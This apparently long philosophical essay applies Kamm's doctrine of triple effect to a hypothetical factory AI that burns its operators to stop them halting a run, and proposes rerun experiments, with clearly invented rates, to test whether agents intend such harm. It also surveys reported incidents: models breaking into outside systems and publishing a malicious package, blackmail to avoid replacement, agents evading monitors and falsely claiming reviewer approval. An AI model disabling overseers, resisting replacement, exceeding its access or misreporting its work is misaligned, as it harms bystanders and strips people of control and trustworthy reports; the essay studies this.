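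Kamm based a moral principle, the doctrine of triple effect, on the distinction. According to Otsuka's *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Hurka suggested the name. The doctrine adds a third category, effects that are a condition of our acting, to those we intend and those we merely foresee. In the version that Brand-Ballard quotes in a review of Kamm's 2007 book *Intricate Ethics*, a greater good can justify a lesser evil on which our decision to act depends, provided that we don't intend the evil. Kamm doesn't endorse this without qualification, and in the same book she incorporates it into a more complicated principle that keeps the difference between producing a good and sustaining it. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* includes a formal version of triple effect for machines.

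The doctrine wouldn't permit plan A, because finishing a production run is not a greater good than sparing two people from burns. But if the distinction behind the doctrine is sound, the agent might not have intended the injury, even in Setting 3.

### Problems that the plan creates

Someone defending the factory agent could match the two cases like this:

| Munitions Grief Case | Factory |
|---|---|
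| The attackers bomb the facility | The agent sends the gas through the control room |
| Civilians die | The operators get burned |
| The community grieves | The operators lose their oversight |
| Nobody rebuilds the facility | Nobody halts the run |
| Without the deaths, the attackers would call off the raid | Without the burns, the agent would use the chimney |

On this view, the agent vented the gas because the operators would be unable to interfere, but not in order to stop them from interfering. The burns only protected a run that had already started.

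The match fails in the fourth row. The bombing creates the problem that grief then solves, since the facility would not need rebuilding if it had not been bombed. Likewise, the party creates the mess. In Setting 3, however, the operators would halt a chimney run just as often as a control-room run, so Plan A removes an obstacle that the agent faced whichever route it chose.

Otsuka criticizes Kamm's argument but agrees with her about the Party Case. His reason is that people don't do something in order to soften the bad consequences of doing it. This reasoning can't help the agent in Setting 3, because the risk of a halt was not a consequence of plan A.

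We can check this by imagining that the problem never arises. The host would still give a party if parties made no mess, and the attackers would still bomb the facility if the enemy never rebuilt anything. But if operators never halted a run, the factory agent would compare 90 with 100 and use the chimney. The only advantage of plan A, the control-room route, over plan B was that it disabled the operators, so the injury can't have been a way to protect some other advantage.

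The factory is more like the Party Case in the earlier version where only hot gas pouring into their room would make the operators want to halt the run. The table compares Setting 3 with that version, using Setting 2's outputs and the same 0.2 probability of a halt. (With Setting 3's output of 90, the agent would simply use the chimney, which would now be worth 100.)

| | Operators would halt either plan | Only the venting would alarm them |
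|---|---|---|
| Value of plan A | 90 | 110 |
| Value of the chimney | 80 | 100 |
| Value of plan A if the operators keep their oversight | 72 | 88 |
| Choice if operators never halted any run | Chimney | Plan A |

The loss of oversight tips the choice in both columns, but the agent with alarmed operators also has an independent reason to choose plan A: it yields 10 units of extra output. The operators' reaction counts against the plan, and the burns remove that objection, much as the friends' indebtedness removes the objection about the mess.

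This difference does not depend on the particular figures. As we saw, if the plans differ only in output and face the same risk of a halt, the AI chooses the one with the higher output once oversight is restored. So under these conditions, the loss of oversight can tip the choice only towards the plan with the lower output, which means it can never merely protect a better plan.

Real operators might be in between. Suppose they would halt a chimney run with probability 0.2, and the alarm would raise this to 0.4 for plan A. With outputs of 110 and 100, plan A is worth 110, the chimney 80, and plan A with oversight intact 66. The loss of oversight therefore adds 44 to plan A. Half of this comes from preventing the extra halts that the venting would provoke, and half from removing oversight that the operators would have exercised anyway. Kamm's distinction could excuse at most the first half.

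### Whether there was ever a separate problem

Even the agent with alarmed operators may not qualify for Kamm's excuse. Pruss (2022), in *Triple effect, looping trolley and felix culpa*, objects to her treatment of the Loop Case, in which a diverted trolley would loop back and hit the five if it did not hit one man first. Kamm holds that diverting the trolley creates a new danger to the five, from behind, and that the man's presence deals with this danger. Pruss replies that because the man is there, the five were never in danger from behind. Similarly, we could say that operators who will get burned before they can reach a button were never going to halt the run, so the burns don't solve a problem.

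A reader of Pruss's blog answered that the host in the Party Case also knows that the guests will clean up. The reader suggested a variant in which Sam gives a party because his friends will feel too indebted to leave a mess. The mess never happens, but Sam still doesn't seem to give the party in order to make his friends feel indebted. This is a good answer because Kamm needs to claim only that the plan would have created a problem if it had not also caused the harm.

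Pruss and Liao also object that Kamm has to say the person who diverts the trolley aims to prevent it from hitting the five from the front. But being hit from behind is just as bad, so the goal must be to prevent the trolley from hitting them at all, and stopping it with the man's body is part of achieving that goal. Otsuka makes the related point that diverting the trolley doesn't reduce the danger to the five if we leave aside the fact that hitting the man will stop it.

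The factory agent has a similar difficulty. A halted run is worth nothing to it, so it is odd to describe "more output, provided that nobody halts the run" as a separate goal. Its goal is a finished run with a high output. Alarmed operators would stand in the way of that goal, and burning them would remove the obstacle. The Munitions Grief Case has the same difficulty, since the attackers have no use for a destroyed facility unless it stays destroyed.

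Pruss thinks the structure works when the original aim is worth achieving by itself. In his theological example, God allows Adam and Eve free will, knowing that they may sin, because great goods will come from their sin. Those goods answer the objection that they may sin, but Pruss thinks free will would be worth having even without them. The party likewise gives its host some fun before anyone has to clean up, but the factory agent gains nothing from a run that somebody halts.

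Norcross (2008), in *Off Her Trolley?*, doubts Kamm's whole approach. He calls many of her distinctions metaphysically suspect, including the one between producing a good and sustaining it, and thinks she divides threats too finely. He also reports that his students were much less willing to divert an ordinary runaway trolley after considering a surgeon who kills one patient for his organs. That should make us cautious about relying heavily on our reactions to the party and bombing cases.

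### Would the agent take an extra step?

Kamm proposes an additional test to separate acting because of an effect from acting in order to produce it. Suppose the attackers in the Munitions Grief Case destroy the facility, then discover that the civilians have survived and could be killed by a further act that is easy, risk-free and impossible to detect. If the attackers would do it, they intended the deaths when they bombed; otherwise they didn't, even though they would not have bombed without expecting the civilians to die.

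In the factory example, we suppose that the agent has vented the gas through the control room and finds the operators unhurt. We then test whether it would take a further step. A step that jams the door to the controls tests whether the agent was aiming at the loss of oversight. A step that hurts the operators but leaves them able to halt the run tests whether it wanted them hurt for some reason other than the loss of oversight. The step must also carry a small enough penalty. Disabling the operators adds 18 to the value of plan A in Setting 3, so the agent would refuse a step with a penalty of 20 even if it had chosen plan A purely to disable them.

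The test resembles one of three marks of intention that Kamm takes from Michael Bratman. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which help people to organise what they do over time. In Kamm's version of the functions described earlier, as Liao reports it, someone who intends to bring about a result will:

1. look for means of bringing it about;
2. try another way if the first one fails;
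3. rule out other intentions that conflict with it.

Kamm argues that the person who diverts the trolley in the Loop Case need not have any of these marks. The person notices that the diverted trolley will hit the man, but doesn't search for ways to hit him. If the trolley were going to jump over the man, the person need not be willing to give it an extra push to make it hit him. And the person can consistently divert the trolley and then try to pull the man clear, because if the rescue succeeds, the five are no worse off than if the trolley had not been diverted.

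We can look for the same marks in the factory agent. It may have searched for ways to disable the operators, or it may have compared ways of venting the gas and noticed that one would disable them. If they are unhurt, it may or may not try again. The rescue is harder to compare. The five were going to die anyway, so someone who diverts the trolley loses nothing by trying to save the man. The factory agent could have used a chimney worth 80 instead. If it chose plan A and then gave the operators heatproof suits, it would be left with a plan worth 72. In Setting 3 it can't intend to protect them without undermining its reason for choosing the plan.

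### Liao's enemies and dinners

Liao argues that Kamm's version of the marks excludes clear cases of intention. In his Mortal Enemy Case, we are at a party when our mortal enemy asks us to pass a tray. We happen to notice that it holds nuts, which he doesn't know are there and which would kill him because he is allergic. We had no plan to kill him and didn't search for a way to do it. Politeness requires us to pass the tray anyway. But if we pass it because the nuts will kill him, we surely intend to kill him.

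In a second version, we also would not try to kill him by any other means if he decided not to eat the nuts. Liao thinks we still intend to kill him when we pass the tray. If Liao is right, someone can intend a harm without being committed to trying again, which is a problem for the extra-step test.

Taking the extra step is better evidence of an intention than refusing it is of innocence. Kamm could ask why anyone who wanted an enemy dead would refuse a free, safe and undetectable way to kill him. But someone might be willing to let the nuts kill an enemy and be too squeamish to do anything more direct, and that squeamishness wouldn't make passing the nuts innocent. An agent's refusal supports the claim that it never aimed at the harm if it refuses because it has no use for the harm, but supports it very little if it refuses because the step looks too much like an attack.

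Liao also doubts that the distinction matters morally. In his Dinner Case, we invite a very wealthy friend to an expensive restaurant to enjoy his company. We wouldn't go if we expected to pay, but we know he will be so pleased that he will insist on paying. On Kamm's account, we arrange the dinner because he will pay, not in order to make him pay. Liao thinks we are still taking advantage of him. In a second version, we agree to pay the bill ourselves, say nothing about its size, and refuse his first offers to pay. Liao thinks we may still be treating him as a source of money, because we can be willing to risk paying and still count on him to pay.

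Kamm defends the party host by arguing that the guests who clean up only remove a problem that they themselves present, and don't leave the host better off than if they had never come. Liao replies that friends shouldn't merely try to break even with each other. The factory is a more serious difficulty for Kamm's defense, because disabling the operators also removes only an obstacle that they themselves present, and leaves the agent no better off than if the control room had been empty. The same is true of killing a witness. Something else must therefore make the party innocent, perhaps the small size of the harm or the fact that the guests enjoy themselves too.

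Philosophers disagree about whether the difference between intending an effect and being motivated by it matters morally. In *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* (2010), Masek follows Kamm in drawing this distinction and argues that it matters because whether an act is permissible depends partly on how it forms the agent's character. Markoč rejects the doctrines of both double and triple effect because he thinks intentions do not directly affect whether an act is permissible. Even if Liao is right that relying on a harm is as bad as intending it, the distinction could still help to predict behaviour, because an agent that only takes advantage of injuries is less dangerous than one that would set about causing them.

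### An agent that takes every improvement

An unconstrained maximiser of expected utility takes any available step that raises expected utility. In Setting 3, suppose it carries out plan A and finds the operators unhurt. The run is now worth 72, because they may halt it. If the agent can disable them without otherwise changing the utility, the value rises to 90, so it does. If the only available step injures them and the agent subtracts 5 for injury, the value is 85, and it still takes the step. By Kamm's own additional test, this agent intended to disable its overseers, so her distinction does not clear it of that intention.

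Looking at the policy the agent adopts before it acts lets us avoid the objection that it formed a new intention when it saw that the operators were unhurt. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the operators will escape injury. Plan A is then worth 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 72 = 88.2, but adding the instruction "disable them if they are unhurt" raises this to 90. A maximiser that can think of this instruction will include it from the start. Including it shows that the agent had already settled on disabling the operators one way or another, though it isn't quite proof that the agent intended the original burns, because the instruction is conditional.

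The other marks support the same conclusion. If we remove the control-room route, the maximiser chooses the next-best way of finishing the run, which may be another route that disables the operators if that route yields more than 80. If we offer it suits for the operators, it declines them because they would reduce its yield by 18. It will also accept any loss up to 18 to keep the operators disabled.

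A maximiser with alarmed operators behaves the same way. Once the gas is in the control room and the operators are unhurt, a step that disables them and has no downside raises the value from 88 to 110. So this agent fails Kamm's test even where the plan creates the problem. A maximising host would fail it too. If his friends did not feel indebted, and he could make them feel that way by mentioning the mess, with no downside, he would mention it. Kamm's examples seem innocent because we imagine people who would not take this extra step.

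The extra-step test therefore gives the same verdicts as the reason test for an unconstrained maximiser, because such an agent takes a free step to produce an effect exactly when the effect would add value.

Otsuka considers a similar worry about the trolley. If the real goal of the person at the lever is to minimise deaths, that person arguably hits the man in order to achieve it. Otsuka replies that the goal could instead be to save the five within limits, so that the person would abandon it if saving them required something sufficiently objectionable. This reply doesn't apply to an unconstrained maximiser, because its goal is the highest total and it has no other grounds for holding back.

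### An agent that may not aim at harm

Suppose we give the agent a rule against any step whose only purpose is to harm or disable someone. Plan A gets rid of the gas, so the rule permits it. The agent chooses plan A because it expects the burns to disable the operators. If the operators turn out to be unhurt, the only purpose of the free step is to disable them, so the agent refuses it and carries on with a run worth 72.

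Kamm gives a harmless example with this structure. Someone wants to open a bottle of wine and is about to carry in a dessert tray on which a friend has put a corkscrew. They think it would be wrong to aim at getting a corkscrew and would make no extra effort to fetch one. But the corkscrew will arrive with the dessert, so they can plan to open the wine. Kamm concludes that we can intend an end and rely on something we know is necessary for it without intending to bring that thing about.

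The extra-step test implies that the agent with the rule did not intend to disable the operators. It has no plan to try again, and its rule excludes an intention to harm them, as Bratman's third mark describes. This defence is most plausible if the venting itself would alarm the operators. The agent then wants the control-room route for its extra output and expects the burns to stop them from responding, but takes no further step to ensure this.

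In Setting 3 the defence is much weaker, because the rule restricts the agent's steps but not how it compares plans. Suppose another control-room route yields 95 and leaves the operators unhurt. It is worth 0.8 × 95 = 76, so the agent prefers the route that burns them, which yields only 90. The person with the tray was going to carry in the dessert anyway, whereas the factory agent chooses this route because it removes oversight.

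The word "only" in the rule also leaves a loophole. If burning the operators saved a trivial amount of fuel, that step would serve another purpose and the rule would permit it. A stricter rule could tell the agent not to count the loss of oversight in a plan's favour. The agent would then value plan A at 72 and use the chimney, as it would if we rewarded it for the output expected with oversight intact. But the loss of oversight would then no longer tip the choice, so the agent wouldn't need Kamm's distinction.

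### An agent that generates plans before ranking them

The remaining possibility is a two-stage agent. A generator proposes ways to vent the gas based only on their output, ignoring the operators. A ranker then predicts each proposal's total value, accounting for the chance that someone will halt the run, and picks the highest. In Setting 3, the generator proposes the chimney for its output of 100 and the control room for its output of 90. The ranker values the chimney at 80 and the control room at 90, so the agent vents the gas into the control room and burns the operators.

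If the operators then turn out to be unhurt, this agent may do nothing. Disabling them would not raise the output of a finished run, so the generator never proposes it. But if someone else adds the step to the list, the ranker scores it higher, 90 to 72. The result of the extra-step test therefore depends on whether the agent has to generate the step itself.

The case against saying that the agent intended to disable the operators is that neither its generator nor any other part looked for a way to disable them, and no part will look for another way if this one fails. The ranker only chose between complete packages, and choosing a package may not mean intending everything in it. Rozeboom discusses this puzzle in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*. If we decide on a whole course of action, including its side effects, and intend whatever we decide on, we seem to intend the side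 effects. Gilbert Harman and Stewart Goetz avoid this conclusion by denying that we decide on whole packages. Bratman and Rozeboom instead deny that we intend everything we decide on. By that reasoning, the factory agent could decide on a package that includes burned operators while intending only to vent the gas and finish the run.

The two stages also closely resemble Kamm's account of the party, in which a host thinks of a party for fun and then works out who will clean up. The generator supplies something like a primary reason, and the ranker checks whether anything spoils it. With alarmed operators, the generator favours the control room for its output of 110, and the ranker confirms that the operators won't be able to interfere.

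The case for saying that the agent did intend to disable the operators begins with the ranker. In Setting 3, the ranker passes over the chimney, which the generator rated higher, only because the other route disables the operators. Bratman's point is more convincing for parts of a package that the agent disregards or puts up with than for the part that made the package win. Although the generator never looks for a way to disable the operators, the ranker will reject a version of plan A with heatproof suits, worth 72, and will choose another disabling route if we remove the first one. The ranker therefore shows two of the three marks, at least among the options that reach it.

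In Setting 3, the case for intention seems stronger than the case against it, because the case for concerns the agent as a whole, while the case against mostly concerns the agent's generator. The two cases are more evenly balanced when the operators are alarmed, since both stages favour plan A for its output and the ranking depends on the injury only because the injury preserves that advantage.

The absence of a deliberate search also matters less as the number of proposals grows. A route whose best output is 100 is worth at most 80 if the operators keep their oversight. Suppose that, purely by chance, one proposal in fifty disables the operators and still yields more than 80. The chance of getting at least one such proposal is about 18% with ten independent proposals and about 98% with 200. The ranker will choose such a plan whenever one is among the proposals.

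## Testing intention in real AI systems

So far we have relied on the factory agent's own figures, but a real agent may have none, and if it has them, we usually can't read them. Unlike a bomber pilot, though, an AI agent can face the same decision hundreds of times without remembering the earlier occasions, so we can run the heatproof suits case as an experiment. We put the agent in a simulated factory, dress the operators in suits in half of the trials, and compare how often it picks plan A. If it picks plan A in 80% of the trials without suits and 20% of the trials with them, then the injury, or something the injury causes, usually determines whether it picks that plan.

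This comparison measures the agent's tendencies, whereas the choice test concerns a single decision. A language model picks its words partly at random, so an agent that usually switches to the chimney might not have switched on the day in question. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) work out what an agent would have done on one occasion. They start from the action it took, infer what they can about the randomness behind that action, and apply what they inferred to the changed situation.

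Earlier methods did this word by word, which can mislead. Suppose an agent in a text game picks option 2, which is to hide from a bear, and in another scene option 2 is to confront a lion. A word-by-word method makes the agent more likely to confront the lion, because it picked option 2 in the first scene. Pona and colleagues instead carry over the meaning of the choice, in this case caution. They also prove that their answers for single occasions average out to the rates that plain reruns would give, so plain reruns are enough for measuring tendencies.

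### Behavioural intention

Ward and colleagues turn this procedure into a definition. Their subjective definition compares expected utilities, while "behavioural intention" compares what the agent does:

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M, with **Y** as under π in W)

M is the agent's environment. Γ gives the policy that the agent adopts in any version of that environment, so Γ(M) is π, the policy we observed. As before, **Y** is a set of outcomes and W lists the circumstances in which we guarantee them. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if the outcome belongs to a minimal set that, once guaranteed, makes the agent adopt a different policy, so we can test for intention without knowing the agent's utilities. In Setting 3, for example, we could arrange for a burst pipe to disable the operators under the chimney plan too, and we would see the agent switch to that plan.

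Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the agent maximises expected utility in every altered version of its environment and picks its original policy over an alternative only when that policy is strictly better. The second condition matters in Setting 2, where guaranteeing both plan A's output and the loss of oversight makes the chimney only as good as plan A. An agent that stuck with plan A in that tie would give an observer no sign that it intended those outcomes.

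Real systems are unlikely to adapt perfectly to every change, and the definition can then attribute intention too readily, because it counts any change in behaviour. If the burst pipe merely confused the agent and it picked the chimney at random, the agent would count as having intended whatever we guaranteed. A graded measure might suit imperfect agents better. *Towards Responsible AI* proposes one, the "intention quotient", for analysing an agent's conduct after it has caused harm.

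In 2024, Ward and colleagues tested their definition of intention on two kinds of AI system, both now old. One was an agent that had learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the far right of each level. When researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, changed course for the coin, and Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get it. The full definition requires checking every group of outcomes, which they admit is infeasible.

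They also tested GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This is evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

Another of their demonstrations was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated a French text containing instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives and no longer had a reason to translate the text once the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues suggest it is more likely that the extra sentence made the model recognise what the text was about or give more weight to avoiding harm. The change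 was supposed to affect only an outcome, but it seems to have affected the model's beliefs or goals.

The same thing could happen in the factory. A sentence about heatproof suits might draw the agent's attention to the danger of the gas and lead it to use the chimney out of caution. We can reduce this risk by mentioning the suits in every trial and changing only whether the operators are wearing them or have left them in a locker.

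### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

Companies now use reruns to investigate real misconduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude language models got into other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

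Anthropic reran models from chosen points in the transcripts after editing what the models had just seen. At the point where Mythos 5 settled on its plan, adding signs that the outside systems were real raised the share of reruns in which it said they might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without those signs, and signs that the systems were fake made no clear difference. When Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

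Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. A record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed how often the model engaged with the company's system, which fell from 69% of reruns to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. An internal research model got into trouble after its assigned target shut down. When Anthropic changed that model's instructions so that it could give up without penalty, it abandoned the exercise every time within four turns of discovering the shutdown.

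These results count against the idea that the models wanted to harm real people as an end in itself. An agent with that goal would have lost interest in systems it took to be fake, and would not have given up so readily. But the results don't show that the harm was only a side effect. Opus 4.7 broke into the company's system to look for the secret information it was supposed to find in the exercise, so the break-in was a means to that end. Mythos 5 also made use of one of its accidental victims, a security company. When the company's system leaked its login details, the model used them to get into the company's database.

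Anthropic calls the conduct reckless because the models kept pursuing their tasks even when this could lead to harm, and Mythos 5 did so despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. The company found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to evade oversight. However, a model that is reckless in this sense may also intend the harm as a means. The factory agent would be reckless both in Setting 1, where the injury is useless to it, and in Setting 3, where it picks plan A because of the burns' effects. The edits changed what the models knew about whether their targets were real and whether they had permission, but not whether the harm was useful to them. Telling Opus 4.7 that the secret was not in the company's system and rerunning the test would have been closer to a test of intention.

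Anthropic also built simulated exercises to see how other models would behave. In one, the only solution lay outside the permitted systems, and an automated auditor tried to draw out misconduct. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. Severe harm included deceiving a person and breaking into a third party's system. These figures show which models are more willing to cause harm, but not what the harm was for.

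### The executive who planned to replace the model

Anthropic's agentic misalignment study of June 2025 included a scenario much closer to the factory case. An executive was planning to replace a model, and the model could let the executive die. The victim was therefore also the obstacle, as the operators are in the factory. In other scenarios from that study, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*).

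The rate at which models let the executive die doesn't show why they do it. To find out, we would need to compare the original scenario with one where a colleague will replace the model whether or not the executive survives. If the models save the executive in the second scenario, they let the executive die in the original to prevent the replacement. If they still let the executive die, they may be indifferent or careless, or the executive may stand in the way of some other goal. We would also need a version in which the model could block the replacement without anyone dying, to see whether it would choose that option.

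Later researchers have rerun some of the milder scenarios. *From 8B to Frontier* used Anthropic's test materials on 22 models, with 100 trials per condition, and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before its task. In earlier tests by the same researchers, permissive instructions raised the blackmail rate of a small model, Ministral 8B, from 18% to 68%. Because these tests changed the instructions and not what the blackmail would achieve, they don't show what the blackmail was for.

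Newer models often don't misbehave in these scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports no harmful actions in 48 reruns of the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic reports that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards don't blackmail anyone in testing and get perfect scores on its agentic misalignment evaluations.

A rate of zero is good news, but it makes a test of intention impossible, because removing the benefit of the harm can't reduce the rate further. It is also weak evidence about other situations. Mythos 5 came out after Haiku 4.5 and still behaved badly in the hacking exercises. *Narration-of-Thought* concludes that a real test will need harder, less public scenarios. Lynch and colleagues have since described four other kinds of misconduct in newer models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

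### How often agents disable oversight

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, collects cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It began the collection for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in June 2026. Of these, 18 came from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR leaves out tests that researchers designed to provoke misbehaviour.

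METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) scores each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and for deception, meaning the steps it took to avoid detection or hide evidence. In 25 of the incidents the agent did both, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs. The catalogue therefore contains nothing like plan A, although METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

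Agents evade oversight more often than they disable it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of monitor evasion in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. Such an agent may have the same motive as the factory agent in Setting 3, since the check keeps it from finishing its task. But nobody was hurt in these sessions, so we need an experiment to separate an injury from a loss of oversight.

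### An experiment for the factory

We can vary the operators' injury and their loss of oversight separately, as we did when calculating the value of plan A. This gives four conditions for what happens if the agent sends the gas through the control room:

| | Operators can't halt the run | Operators can halt the run |
|---|---|---|
| Operators injured | The burns stop them from using the controls | They get burned but can halt the run by voice |
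| Operators unhurt | They wear suits, but the gas melts the panel | They wear suits, and the panel works |

In every condition the chimney is available, and using it hurts nobody and leaves oversight intact. The agent learns all this before it chooses. Every version of its instructions mentions the suits, the panel and the voice control, so only the facts about them differ between versions. The factory is simulated, so no one is at risk.

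Suppose we run 200 trials in each condition. **The rates in the following table are invented** to show how we would read the results.

| Invented rates of choosing plan A | Operators can't halt the run | Operators can halt the run |
|---|---|---|
| Operators injured | 64% | 22% |
| Operators unhurt | 71% | 25% |

Restoring the operators' ability to halt the run lowers the rate by 42 points if they are injured and 46 points if they aren't. The loss of oversight is therefore a large part of why the agent chooses plan A. If the agent cared only about output, all four rates would be about the same. Sparing the operators without restoring their oversight doesn't lower the rate, so there is no sign that the agent wants them hurt for any other reason. If it did, the rates in the top row would be higher than those in the bottom row.

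For the original case, where the burns disable the operators, Bennett's remedy is to compare the top left of the table with the bottom right. The rate of choosing plan A drops from 64% to 25%. If there is a fact about what the agent would have done in each trial, then in at least 39 trials out of 100 it would choose plan A in the original condition and the chimney if the operators were protected. So by the choice test, the agent intended the injury in at least 39/64, or about 61%, of the trials in which it chose plan A.

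The table could miss a contributing benefit. With Setting 2's figures, an expected-utility maximiser would choose plan A in all four conditions, even though it gains from the loss of oversight. We can detect this gain by lowering plan A's output until the agent switches to the chimney, which is worth 80. If the operators can't halt the run, the agent switches when plan A's output drops below 80. If they can, it switches below 100, because 0.8 × 100 = 80. The gap between these switching points shows that the loss of oversight counts in favour of plan A, which is what the reason test is meant to detect.

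A further condition carries out the extra-step test. The agent has vented the gas, expecting the burns to disable the operators, and then finds them unhurt and able to halt the run. In each trial we offer it one easy step. These rates are also invented, again with 200 trials for each step:

| Step on offer | Invented rate of taking it |
|---|---|
| Jam the door to the controls | 31% |
| Burn the operators but leave them able to halt the run | 3% |
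| Reset a gauge that affects nothing | 4% |

The gauge measures how often the agent takes a step just because it is offered. The agent burns the operators no more often than that, so it seems to have no separate use for their injuries. It jams the door much more often, which suggests that it was aiming at the loss of oversight in some trials. As before, a refusal is weaker evidence than an acceptance.

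We should offer these steps only in trials where the agent itself chose plan A. Writing that choice into its history would save time, but Anthropic cautions that a model continuing another model's actions may behave differently than it would on its own.

### Threats to validity

Some differences between conditions will be due to chance. With 200 trials in each condition, the 39-point drop has a margin of error of about 9 points at 95% confidence, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 7-point rise when we spare the operators but melt the panel is within its margin of error, which is also about 9 points, so we can't conclude that the agent minds hurting people. We would need about 700 trials per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. *Narration-of-Thought* ran each combination of conditions only three times, and an agent that behaved harmfully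 one time in five would behave well in all three trials about half the time.

More trials won't help if the wording affects the result, so we should write several versions of each condition. We should also classify the agent's choices by the plan they refer to, because if the order of the plans varies, "option 1" may be the chimney in one trial and the control room in the next.

An agent may also suspect that the factory is a test. It might then behave well because it expects someone to be watching, or badly because it thinks the operators aren't real. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that their environment was a simulation. They were right, so it is hard to know how they would behave in a real environment.

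Comparing the four conditions could still be informative if suspicion were equally common in all of them, but a control room where the gas melts the panel and leaves the operators unhurt may seem more contrived than one where they get burned. We can record how often the agent expresses suspicion in each condition and rewrite any condition that stands out. Discarding the suspicious trials could create a new bias, because the remaining trials might no longer be comparable.

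Anthropic's investigation also shows why we shouldn't rely on an agent's own explanation. In its written reasoning during the incident, Mythos 5 clearly treated the evidence it saw as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. Mythos 5 was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm (27% versus 13%) when Anthropic described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read.

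The stated reasoning misled a monitoring system too. An AI monitor flagged around 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. Anthropic now says it should not have relied on what its models said to make such strong claims about what they believed. It still trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. In the factory, a written statement that the agent chose plan A for its speed would be worth recording, but it shouldn't outweigh a 39-point drop when the operators wear suits.

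Another problem with reruns that start partway through a task is that the model's own recent activity seems to make it more likely to continue, which Anthropic calls a "momentum effect". A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns if it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. An agent that is already opening valves might likewise continue with plan A after the plan has lost its advantage, so each factory trial should start before the agent has chosen a plan.

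Even a well-run experiment may not tell us how the agent will behave elsewhere. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. We know how each treatment affects patients' blood pressure and outcomes, and we assume the AI has learned these effects correctly. We now want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level.

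Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that the AI could have learned, both of which fit everything we have observed. In one, with blood pressure fixed, the first treatment succeeds 20% of the time and the second 80%, so the AI would choose the second. In the other, the success rates are 80% and 40%, so it would choose the first. We can't determine which model the AI has by observing the original patients further.

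The problem is less severe if the new condition was already common in the original data, because it is then generally easier to rule out decisions the agent might make. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can do this. A factory's ordinary records, though, would rarely include operators who were burned but able to halt a run, or unhurt but unable to halt it. We would have to simulate those conditions, and an agent that passed in the simulation could still fail in a plant where it had learned of another way to disable its overseers.

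## What follows from calling the harm intended

Suppose we run the factory experiment and conclude that the agent intended to injure its operators. We could use that conclusion to argue that plan A was wrong, to decide how serious an offence it would be in law, or to predict what the agent will do next. It matters most for predicting what the agent will do and least for arguing that the plan was wrong.

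### Does a bad intention make an act wrong?

*Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan 2009) reports that until about 1970, most moral philosophers agreed that an agent's intention could affect whether an act was permissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson and Thomas Scanlon then attacked the idea. The philosopher Holton sums up their criticism as the view that someone deciding whether an act is permissible should look outward, to the action.

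Thomson imagines a dying patient in terrible pain, which only a lethal dose of a drug can relieve. Under double effect, a doctor may give the drug to stop the pain but not in order to kill. If the only doctor available wants the patient dead, or can't work out what she intends, she would have to withhold the drug and leave the patient to suffer. Thomson says that can't be right. The doctor's malice reflects badly on her, but it doesn't reduce the patient's need for the drug.

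Scanlon adapts another of Thomson's examples in *Intention and Permissibility*, by Scanlon and Dancy. A commander describes a raid that would destroy a munitions plant, kill some civilians and probably weaken support for the war, and asks the Prime Minister whether it is permissible. It would be odd for the Prime Minister to reply that the answer depends on what the commander would intend.

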